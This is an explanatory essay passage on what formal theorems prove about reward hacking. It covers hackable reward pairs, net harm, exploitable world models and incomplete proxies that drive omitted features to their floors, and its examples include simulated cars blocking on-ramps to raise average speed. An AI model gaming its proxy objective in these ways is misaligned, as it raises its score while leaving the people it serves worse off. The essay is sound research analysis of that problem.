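# Is Every Objective Gameable? What the Formal Impossibility Results Prove

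## What does the claim that every objective is gameable say?

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system scores ever higher on the measure its designers chose while doing worse at what they wanted. Many writers claim that every objective has a loophole that a strong enough optimiser can exploit, and that this has been proved mathematically. Several theorems bear on the claim, but they differ widely in what they assume and in how bad an outcome they establish.

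### The vocabulary

Most of the theorems use the language of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An *agent* is whatever acts and receives the score, such as a household robot that tidies up. Its *policy* is the rule it follows to choose an action in each situation, such as "if there is a mug on the table, carry it to the sink". A policy can also choose actions at random. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

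The *expected return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. If a delivered mug earns 1 and a broken one costs 5, a robot that delivers nine mugs in ten and breaks the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 per mug. Over long runs researchers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ per step, so the value of a policy π is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

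where r_t is the reward at step t.

The *true objective* is the function that scores behaviour exactly as the designer wants it scored, whether or not anyone can write it down. For the robot's owner, it might be a clean house with everything where it belongs. The *proxy* is the objective that the agent actually optimises, such as how little clutter is visible. A robot can score well on this proxy by pushing things under the table. *Gaming* a proxy means raising it in a way that lowers the true objective. In reinforcement learning, this is called "reward hacking".

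The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed an early version of this worry in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target has exceptions, and Goodhart helped work out one of them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies people who know a scoring formula and can falsify their data at a known cost. In the simplest version, everyone inflates a given item by the same predictable amount, so the statistician can lower every score by a constant and get predictions as good as those from honest data, although people still waste effort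 on the falsification.

### From saying to "inevitable"

Recent papers make the claim much more strongly. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) call it "not an engineering failure but a structural inevitability", though they prove only that an agent under incomplete evaluation does less well than it could have. Working developers seem to hold a milder view. According to Dharna and colleagues, experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, but not necessarily all.

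The survey rests its "inevitable" on what it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Suppose the true objective depends on a rich set of features z, among them truthfulness, tone and safety. No evaluator can measure all of z, so training uses a score e = C(z), where C is a lossy compression that gives many different behaviours the same number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal marks. Wang and colleagues then name three forces that turn this loss into hacking:

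- *objective compression*, which creates blind spots where true value drops and the score stays high;
- *optimisation amplification*, the search pressure that pushes policies into those blind spots;
- *evaluator–policy co-adaptation*, in which the evaluator and the system under training adjust to each other and the blind spots persist.

This is a hypothesis, as its name indicates. The survey derives no theorem from it, and its wording changes from "inevitable" to "recurring" by the conclusion. The first step of the reasoning also has a gap. If the valid and the fabricated proof get equal marks, an optimiser has no reason to prefer the fabrication unless something else favours it. The survey's explanation is that high scores take less computation to get in the blind spots. That may often be true, but it is a claim about effort and training that has to be established case by case. Wahi (2026),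 in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same objection: "Compression is not, by itself, proof that hacking must occur." A single number can preserve all the ordering that a particular task needs.

### Four grades of failure

"Gameable" covers at least four different situations. The mildest is *misranking*, in which the proxy and the true objective rank two policies in opposite orders. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions a *hackable pair* when this happens anywhere in a given set of policies, meaning that the set contains policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

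Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The proxy counts the number of clean rooms.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 4.5 |
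| All three | 3 | 5.5 |

The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5), so the pair of objectives is hackable. Yet this is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of plans, and fully optimising the proxy would still lead to the owner's best plan, which is to clean everything.

Misranking can still do damage before training reaches the optimum, because training moves through a sequence of policies and may stop at any of them. A robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its proxy but lowers its true value, which is gaming by the definition above. Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict definition because nobody can predict the path training will take. They concede that it is conservative, and that a hackable proxy might be safe in some approximate sense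 or under limited optimisation.

The next grade is *shortfall*, where the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the best available policy. Suppose cleaning the kitchen takes as long as cleaning the attic and bedroom together, and the robot has time for only one or the other. The proxy favours the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 on the true objective, over the kitchen, which is worth 3. The owner loses half a point but still comes home to a cleaner house. Calling this "hacking" seems a stretch, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that mediocre results need not count as hacking.

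Their own definition requires *net harm*, meaning that optimising the proxy leaves things worse than some reference policy would have. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true objective is to cut total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. On the true objective, where less negative is better, simulated human driving scored about −2,300, cars trained directly on the true objective about −900, and cars trained on the proxy about −57,000.

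Net harm always depends on the choice of reference. The robot short of time does no net harm compared with a robot that stays idle, but it does net harm compared with one that always cleans the kitchen. Some exploits do no harm at all. Wahi reports a system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision at finding defects did not change, so the score had stopped being evidence of progress even though true performance had not fallen.

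The most serious grade is *unbounded harm*, in which true value falls without limit as an optimiser pushes the proxy further. This cannot happen in the three-room house, where the worst plan scores 0. A theorem of this grade has to assume that true value has no lower bound, and that assumption deserves as much attention as the conclusion.

A proof of a severe grade of gameability generally also proves the milder grades. The reverse does not hold, and much of the confusion comes from unknowingly treating proof of a milder grade as proof of a more severe one. The word "hackable" makes this mistake easier because Skalse and colleagues use it to mean misranking, while Laidlaw and colleagues use it to mean net harm. The room-counting proxy is hackable only in the first sense.

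Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the same slide at greater length in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, "making misspecification inevitable". That is plausible, but misspecification means only that the objective differs from the intent. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant differs from it yet still ranks everything correctly. They go on to say in their introduction that a regime in which the developer's utility can fall without bound "plausibly represents the default". That conclusion depends almost entirely on further premises about the shape of the error.

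### Existence and discovery

All four grades describe policies that exist. Whether a real optimiser finds them is a separate, empirical question, called *discovery*. Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those a particular search will reach. In best-of-n selection, for example, a system draws n candidate outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. If one output in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer, a search over 100 candidates will come across such an output about once in 10,000 tries. With enough draws, or with training that makes the exploit more common, the search can become likely to find it.

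So even if a theorem proves that a bad policy exists, a given system may not adopt it, and a long run without incidents does not rule out that such a policy exists.

### Which proxies?

The meaning of the claim also depends on the order of "every" and "some". One version is that for every proxy, there is some true objective for which maximizing the proxy gives a bad result. This is true and takes one line to prove, because the true objective could be the negative of the proxy. If the proxy counts clean rooms, for example, and the owner wants every room left alone, the plan with the highest score is the worst possible. The argument works for any proxy that is not constant, but it doesn't show whether the proxy suits the actual owner. The reverse version, that for every true objective there is some proxy that gives a bad result when maximized, is no more informative. Laidlaw and colleagues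 note that rewarding a system with minus the true reward makes true performance collapse, but that the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy.

The claim that would matter is that, for a fixed true objective, every proxy designers might really write down fails, and reversing a sign does not prove this.

Taken literally, "every objective is gameable" is false. The true objective is itself an objective, and nobody can game it as a proxy for itself, because nobody can raise and lower it at once. The same holds if we add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number. Defenders of the claim will fairly reply that nobody has the true objective available. The question is then which proxies people can produce, which depends on how well they can describe what they want, how much they can measure and how much effort they will spend. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026),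 for instance, ties the safety of a proxy to how much information goes into specifying it.

Citations of the theorem by Skalse and colleagues tend to leave this out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits them with the view that "most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree", and Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, cite them for the claim that exploits exist against any non-trivial proxy. But Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, so no reward function is hackable on its own. For such pairs, their theorem establishes only misranking, the mildest grade.

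### What to ask of a theorem

For any result that people cite in support of the claim, we can ask which grade it reaches and which proxies it covers. It may cover all proxies, or only those that leave something out, have a certain kind of error, or fall below a certain length.

Whether a proxy misranks policies also depends on which policies the theorem admits. If the owner's value for the kitchen is changed from 3 to 2, counting rooms no longer misranks any of the eight plans. But if the robot can also act at random, the misranking returns, even with the same proxy and the same owner's values. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected proxy score of 1.2 and an expected true value of 1.5. One that always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 1, but a higher true value, 2.

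Finally, a theorem with a broad name can depend on narrow assumptions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) contains a theorem titled "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers). The theorem assumes, among other things, that the user cares only about what the system does and that the reward depends only on the text it writes. Under those assumptions, a gap between what the system says and what it does is unsurprising, and the theorem doesn't apply if the designer rewards the system's actions themselves.

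## When can a proxy be trusted never to misrank two policies?

Two kinds of proxy can never misrank two policies in a given set. The first orders the whole set the same way as the true objective, and Skalse and colleagues call two such reward functions *equivalent* on the set. The second, which they call *trivial* on the set, gives every policy the same score, so it never contradicts the true objective but also gives an optimiser no basis for choosing between policies. A pair of reward functions is always unhackable if the two are equivalent or if either one is trivial.

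A designer would like a proxy that ignores some of the distinctions in the true objective but never contradicts it. Ordinary functions of a number can be related in this way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, gives the example of tanh, which rises everywhere, and a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is flat elsewhere. The step function loses most of the detail in tanh, but it never goes down when tanh goes up. Skalse and colleagues proved that reward functions do not behave like this over most sets of policies. If they did, designers could safely leave some distinctions out of a proxy.

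### Visit counts

The proof concerns a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. The process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and the discount factor γ. Rewards are *Markov*, meaning the reward for a step depends only on that step.

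A policy's *visit count* for a state s and an action a is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The expected return is then a weighted sum of the visit counts, with the rewards as weights:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Skalse and colleagues use a small environment that we can picture as a robot moving between two rooms, A and B. The robot starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Suppose the robot earns 0 for staying in A, 3 for going from A to B, 2 for going from B to A and 1.2 for staying in B.

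| Policy | Stays in A | A to B | B to A | Stays in B | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always choose B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The visit counts in each row add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Laidlaw and colleagues rescale these counts to add up to 1 and call the result the *occupancy measure*.

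The visit counts depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward. So we can think of each policy as a point in space and each reward function as a direction, and the expected return is how far the point lies along that direction. Two rewards that point in different directions will rank some pairs of points differently. They rank two policies differently only if the policy set contains such a pair.

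### The mixing argument

The proof is easiest for *non-stationary* policies, whose choices can depend on everything that has happened so far, rather than *stationary* policies, whose choices depend only on the current state. An agent with a memory can toss a weighted coin at the start and use the result to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of any two non-trivial reward functions that never misrank a pair of these non-stationary policies.

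1. Some policy π* is best by both rewards. If there were none, we could take the policy with the highest J₂ among those that are best by J₁, and the policy with the highest J₁ among those that are best by J₂, and the two rewards would rank them in opposite orders. For the same reason, some policy π⊥ is worst by both.
2. Let π_λ be the policy that plays π* with probability λ and π⊥ otherwise. Because expected return is linear, J₁(π_λ) climbs in a straight line from the worst value to the best as λ goes from 0 to 1, and so does J₂(π_λ).
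3. Any policy π therefore ties with exactly one mixture by the first reward, π_α, and with exactly one by the second, π_β.
4. Suppose α is smaller than β, and let δ be halfway between them. Then π_δ beats π by the first reward, because δ > α, and loses to π by the second, because δ < β. That is a misranking, which contradicts the starting assumption. The case α > β fails in the same way, so α = β.
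5. Every policy thus sits at the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both scales, and the two rewards order all policies identically.

So for an agent with a memory, there is nothing between a trivial proxy and an equivalent one.

### Theorem 1

A stationary agent cannot toss a coin between two policies and then stick to the result. In a hallway, a stationary policy that mixes "always go left" and "always go right" has to choose a direction afresh at every step, and may go back and forth in the middle. The conclusion still holds. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues states that, in any environment, if a set Π of stationary policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. A set of policies is *open* if we can change the action probabilities of any policy in it slightly, in every possible way, and remain in the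 set.

The proof represents each policy by its visit counts. An open set of policies fills a small, full-dimensional region of the space of visit counts. Within that region, the points that tie with a given policy under the first reward form a flat sheet, and so do the points that tie with it under the second. If the sheets cross at an angle, the wedge between them contains a policy that scores higher than the given policy under one reward and lower under the other. The sheets must therefore coincide to avoid misranking. Because both returns are linear in the visit counts, sheets that coincide in one small region coincide everywhere, and the rewards agree on the whole policy set.

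The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies because that set contains an open set. It applies to three smaller sets for the same reason: policies whose expected return is within ε of the best, for any ε above zero; nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1; and policies close to a given starting policy.

In their abstract, Skalse and colleagues write that over all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Their theorem is weaker, because it also allows two non-constant reward functions to be unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies the same way. A reward function and the same function multiplied by two are one example, and there are more such pairs than it may seem.

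Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as covering only multiples of the true reward, but Skalse gives an exact characterisation in which scaling is one of three permitted changes. Two reward functions order all policies identically, in a given environment, if and only if one can turn one into the other by combining these:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A designer might use it to reward a robot for carrying a mug closer to the sink. The robot cannot farm this bonus by walking back and forth, because over a whole run the added terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the policy.
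- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Paying 2 for heads and nothing for tails is then as good as paying 1 for any toss of a fair coin.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. By Skalse's dimension count, shaping and redistribution can change those numbers in 370 independent ways without affecting the order of any two policies. So a safe proxy can look quite unlike the true reward. But it must match the true reward in the other 30 dimensions, up to a common scale, because those dimensions determine how the true reward ranks policies.

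### The cleaning robot, with and without chance

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner now values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 each, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. This proxy misranks two policies because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

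The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out only the kitchen, and it never misranks any two of the eight fixed plans. A plan that scores higher on this proxy must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The lower-scoring plan can make up only one room, by cleaning the kitchen, so it can at best tie on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which omissions are safe, so one has to check that the proxy doesn't reverse any pair of plans.

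Once the robot may act at random, this proxy also misranks policies, as counting rooms did. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, it scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy above the second, even though the first does half as much good.

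The mixing argument gives a similar pair of policies. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up the true scale but at the bottom of the proxy's. Halfway between a third and zero is a sixth, so consider a robot that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. Its proxy score is 1/3, above the kitchen-only robot's 0, but its true score is 1/2, below the kitchen-only robot's 1.

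A proxy can still misrank two policies when both are almost predictable. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen, and another idles on 99 days out of 100 and cleans the attic on the hundredth. Each does the same thing at least 99% of the time. The near-idle robot scores 0.01 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.01, while the kitchen robot scores 0 and has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the near-idle robot higher. The proxy can also misrank high-scoring policies. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom gets the maximum proxy score, 2, and has a true value of 2. One that cleans all three rooms 95% of the time and otherwise rests gets a lower proxy score, 1.9, but has a higher true value, 2.85.

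Over the fixed plans, [1, 1, 0] has another weakness, which the definition of hackability does not cover. Cleaning all three rooms and cleaning all but the kitchen both earn the maximum proxy score, so an optimiser may leave the kitchen dirty. The owner is then worse off, but the proxy has not misranked the two plans, because the definition does not count a tie as a misranking. The extreme case is a trivial proxy, for which every policy is optimal.

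### Finite sets of policies

One proxy stopped misranking policies when the robot was restricted to fixed plans, and Skalse and colleagues generalise this result in their Theorem 2. They prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that includes at least two with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that never misranks the policies in the set and is not equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set.

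The proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every strict preference. Because the values change continuously, two policies must tie before their order reverses. At the first such tie, the reward function treats as equal two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it has not reversed any preference. The only requirement is that the path avoid reward functions that are trivial on the set, meaning those that give every policy in it the same value.

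Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the route cannot always do so, and that the theorem needs the extra condition that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line. If they do, the order of the policies depends only on whether reward rises or falls along that line. A proxy then agrees with the true reward completely, reverses it completely, or ranks all the policies equally. With only two policies, for example, any non-trivial reward must prefer one or the other. Bhamidipaty and colleagues regard the correction as minor, since larger sets of policies easily satisfy the condition.

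Skalse and colleagues also study a stricter relation, in which a proxy is a *simplification* of the true reward if it keeps every tie, turns at least one strict preference into a tie and reverses no strict preference. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because the owner is indifferent between a clean attic and a clean kitchen and the proxy breaks that tie. In the two-room example, lowering the reward for staying in B from 1.2 to 1 does give a simplification. The four returns become 1, 1, 3 and 5, so the two worst policies tie and the rest of the ranking is unchanged.

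Not every merger is available, because linearity links the four returns. Whatever the rewards, the visit counts in the table imply

$$J(\text{switch}) = 2J(\text{choose A}) + 2J(\text{choose B}) - 3J(\text{stay put}).$$

Suppose we merge the two middle policies, "stay put" and "choose B". By the equation, the return of switching is then twice the return of choosing A minus the return of staying put. Switching therefore remains at least as good as staying put only if choosing A is too. But choosing A started out worse than staying put, so we can avoid a reversal only by making all four returns equal, which makes the merger trivial.

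Theorem 3 turns this reasoning into a test. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let z be the number of those directions along which the proxy must be constant to keep the true reward's ties. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when z ≤ d − 2. When d − z is at least 2, there is enough room to rotate the reward gradually while keeping its ties. When it is 1, the only proxies that keep the ties are multiples of the true reward. In the two-room example, d is 2 and z starts at 0, so one merger is possible. That merger raises z to 1, and any further merger makes all the policies equal. The test printed by Skalse and colleagues counts independent visit-count vectors instead of independent differences between them, which makes d one too large. It therefore wrongly passes a set of two policies and needs the same kind of repair as Theorem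 2.

For infinite sets of policies that contain no open set, there is no general answer. Suppose A, B and C are three policies, listed from highest true value to lowest, and a proxy ranks A first and ties B with C. The proxy never misranks two policies in the set made up of A and all mixtures of B and C. But in the set made up of B and all mixtures of A and C, it ranks a mixture of C with a little A above B, even though that mixture has a lower true value.

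These positive results give designers little practical help. The proof of Theorem 2 constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, so anyone able to carry out the construction would already have the reward that the proxy is meant to replace. The proxy also stops being safe once the agent can randomise, as the cleaning robot did.

### Right reward, wrong model

A system can misrank two policies even when its reward function is correct. Many systems plan with a *world model*, a learned predictor of what will happen after each action. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model *exploitable* when, under the same reward function, one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

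Skalse's proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over to imperfect models, because it compares two directions in a single space of visit counts, and a policy's visit counts in a wrong model differ from its visit counts in reality. Bhamidipaty and colleagues look at how the expected returns in the model and in reality respond to small changes in the policy. If a small change raises one return and lowers the other, the policies before and after it are misranked. If no policy in an open set allows such a change, the two returns always rise together there, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to prove that the two orderings are the same everywhere. So on any policy set that contains an open set, an imperfect model is exploitable unless it orders all policies correctly or one of the two returns is constant. The same proof covers faulty rewards and yields Theorem 1 as a special case.

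They report that nothing like Theorem 2 holds for finite policy sets, and they give a counterexample with two states, two actions and one rewarded action in each state. It has three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one takes it in only one of the states, and one never takes it. Every possible model ranks the policies in that order. A counterpart of Theorem 2 would guarantee a model that is unexploitable but non-equivalent, and no such model exists here. No exploitable model exists either, so the example rules out a general existence theorem without showing any danger. Which finite policy sets are safe remains an open question.

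A more useful result comes from allowing small reversals. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies that the model and reality rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured as the greatest difference it can make to the probability of any set of next states. Then no pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

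$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a model error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler but more cautious rule keeps the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10.

Their example for showing that the formula is exact also shows how a small error grows with the horizon. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state it cannot leave. One of its two actions is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk of falling at each step. The model swaps the two. Over 10 steps, the safe policy is worth 10 and the risky one about 9.2. Over 100 steps, they are worth 100 and about 50, so a planner using the model picks the risky action and loses about half the available value, although no probability in the model is wrong by more than one percentage point.

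### How much a misranking matters

That loss comes from the particular example. The general theorem, like Theorem 1, guarantees only that some reversed pair exists, and the reversal can be very small. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy is [1.001, 1, 1] and the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. By Theorem 1, this proxy misranks some pair of random policies. For example, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom with a 0.05% chance of also cleaning the kitchen, a mistake that loses the owner 0.0005 of a room. No misranking by this proxy can lose as much as 0.001 of a room, and fully optimising it still cleans the whole house. More generally, a bound on how far the proxy's value can differ from the true value of any policy also limits the loss from a misranking. The theorem doesn't capture this difference in severity, and treats [1.001, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] as equally hackable.

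The definition also treats all reversals alike, regardless of which way an optimiser is likely to move. For any dishwashing reward, there is presumably some elaborate behaviour that washes no dishes but does enormous good, which is enough to make the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to solve climate change during training, so a proxy that steers it away from doing so does no harm. They are more worried about simple behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true value. An agent may find these early in training, leading the designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as training continues. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

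The results also apply only to finite environments and Markov rewards. Skalse and colleagues leave more general settings to future work, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues list the restriction to finite states and actions as a limitation of their theorems.

Skalse and colleagues draw some conclusions that go beyond Theorem 1. They argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broad values, so reward functions must encode those values or risk being hacked. They also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Theorem 1 supports the claims about hackability, provided that the rewards are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one, but the claims about what rewards must encode and whether they can be safely optimised need further support. A dishwashing reward misranks some policies when they are judged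 by everything people care about, but whether optimising it does damage depends on how large the misrankings are and whether training encounters them.

Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition "clearly too restrictive", which is a large part of their case for requiring net harm instead. A proxy can avoid net harm without being equivalent to the true reward. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a version of their definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that optimising the repaired rewards never produces a policy worse than the reference policy.

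## What happens when the proxy leaves out something that matters?

Hackability does not measure how much harm a misranking does. To predict that harm, we have to assume something about what is wrong with the proxy. A common assumption is that the proxy includes only some of the things the designer cares about. For example, a school might care about both test scores and curiosity but reward only test scores.

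### A world with a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that the designer cares about. Their model makes four assumptions:

- True value U goes up whenever any feature goes up and the others stay the same.
- A cost function C also goes up with every feature, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are affordable. The agent therefore cannot raise everything at once.
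- Each feature i has a lower bound b_i, which we can call its floor.
- The proxy goes up with every feature it mentions, but it leaves out at least one.

The optimiser moves the world gradually from a starting state through feasible states, and the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value. The model puts no other restriction on the route.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. A state is feasible if x and y are both at least 0 and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True value is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64.

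Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. An optimiser that wastes nothing spends the remaining 4 units on happiness, then starts trading beauty for more happiness.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first and then falls well below where it began. Each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08 units.

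### Why unmentioned features fall to their floors

Beauty ends at zero because of a general result, Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the optimisation settled at a state where some feature omitted from the proxy was still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, because higher levels of any feature use more of them. The optimiser could then use those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. So the state did not maximise the proxy, and the optimisation could not have settled there.

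Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption that the mentioned features are valuable, so it also covers a proxy that measures something worthless in itself, such as a citation count that the designer chose because it correlates with good research.

The model's most important assumption is that every feature competes with the proxy for the same limited resources, so reducing any feature always frees some for the optimiser to use. Many real features are not like this. Neglecting a painting on the wall doesn't help a robot clean the floor, and a school that exhausts its teachers may get worse test scores. Neth also mentions that an optimiser may lack the control to push every feature down, though he thinks it unwise to count on that.

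Reaching the floor isn't necessarily bad, either. If a cleaning robot's proxy leaves out the kitchen, the robot will leave the kitchen dirty, but the owner loses nothing if it was already dirty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the result of their theorem "may not even be suboptimal", and they need a further condition to show that the owner ends up worse off.

### When the loss can be arbitrarily large

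The condition, *compactness*, is that for every level of value u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, if we change the world far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the resource limit or becomes worth less than u. The condition does not include the floors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if driving the proxy to its highest feasible value always brings true value down to u or below. Their Theorem 2 states that compactness holds if and only if the following condition does. For every level u, every continuous proxy that omits at least one feature, and every omitted feature k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

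The result follows from compactness, which guarantees that for any level u of true value, however terrible, one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can reduce feature k further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. If the floor of k is low enough to allow this, the proxy's maximum is higher than the score of any state worth at least u, so an optimiser that reaches the maximum must have let true value fall below u.

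We can watch this happen by lowering the floor on beauty in the example.

| Floor on beauty | Happiness at the proxy's maximum | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Happiness can never exceed about 4.32, so once the floor is low, lowering it by another unit reduces true value by almost one unit.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. They prove that compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity never increases, and tends to zero, as the feature grows. The result also requires that value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each feature, and that the marginal cost of raising a feature never approaches zero.

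The proviso about floors limits what the theorem shows. In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off". But the theorem fixes the level u first and then requires a floor low enough for true value to reach u. In any one world the floors are fixed, and true value cannot be lower than it is when every feature is at its floor. Harm is therefore unbounded only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors.

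In the paper's example, a content recommender affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. True value is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the proxy adds up only ad revenue and engagement quality, it is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the others are 0, which gives a true value of about 14.1.

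Whether users lose depends on where the recommender starts. If the four features begin at 2, 2, 6 and 6, their total falls from 16 to 14.1, but if they begin at 1, 1, 5 and 5, it rises from 12 to 14.1. Lower floors would make no difference, because negative numbers have positive squares, so pushing diversity below zero uses up budget instead of freeing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but below zero it violates their assumption that cost increases with every feature.

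### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

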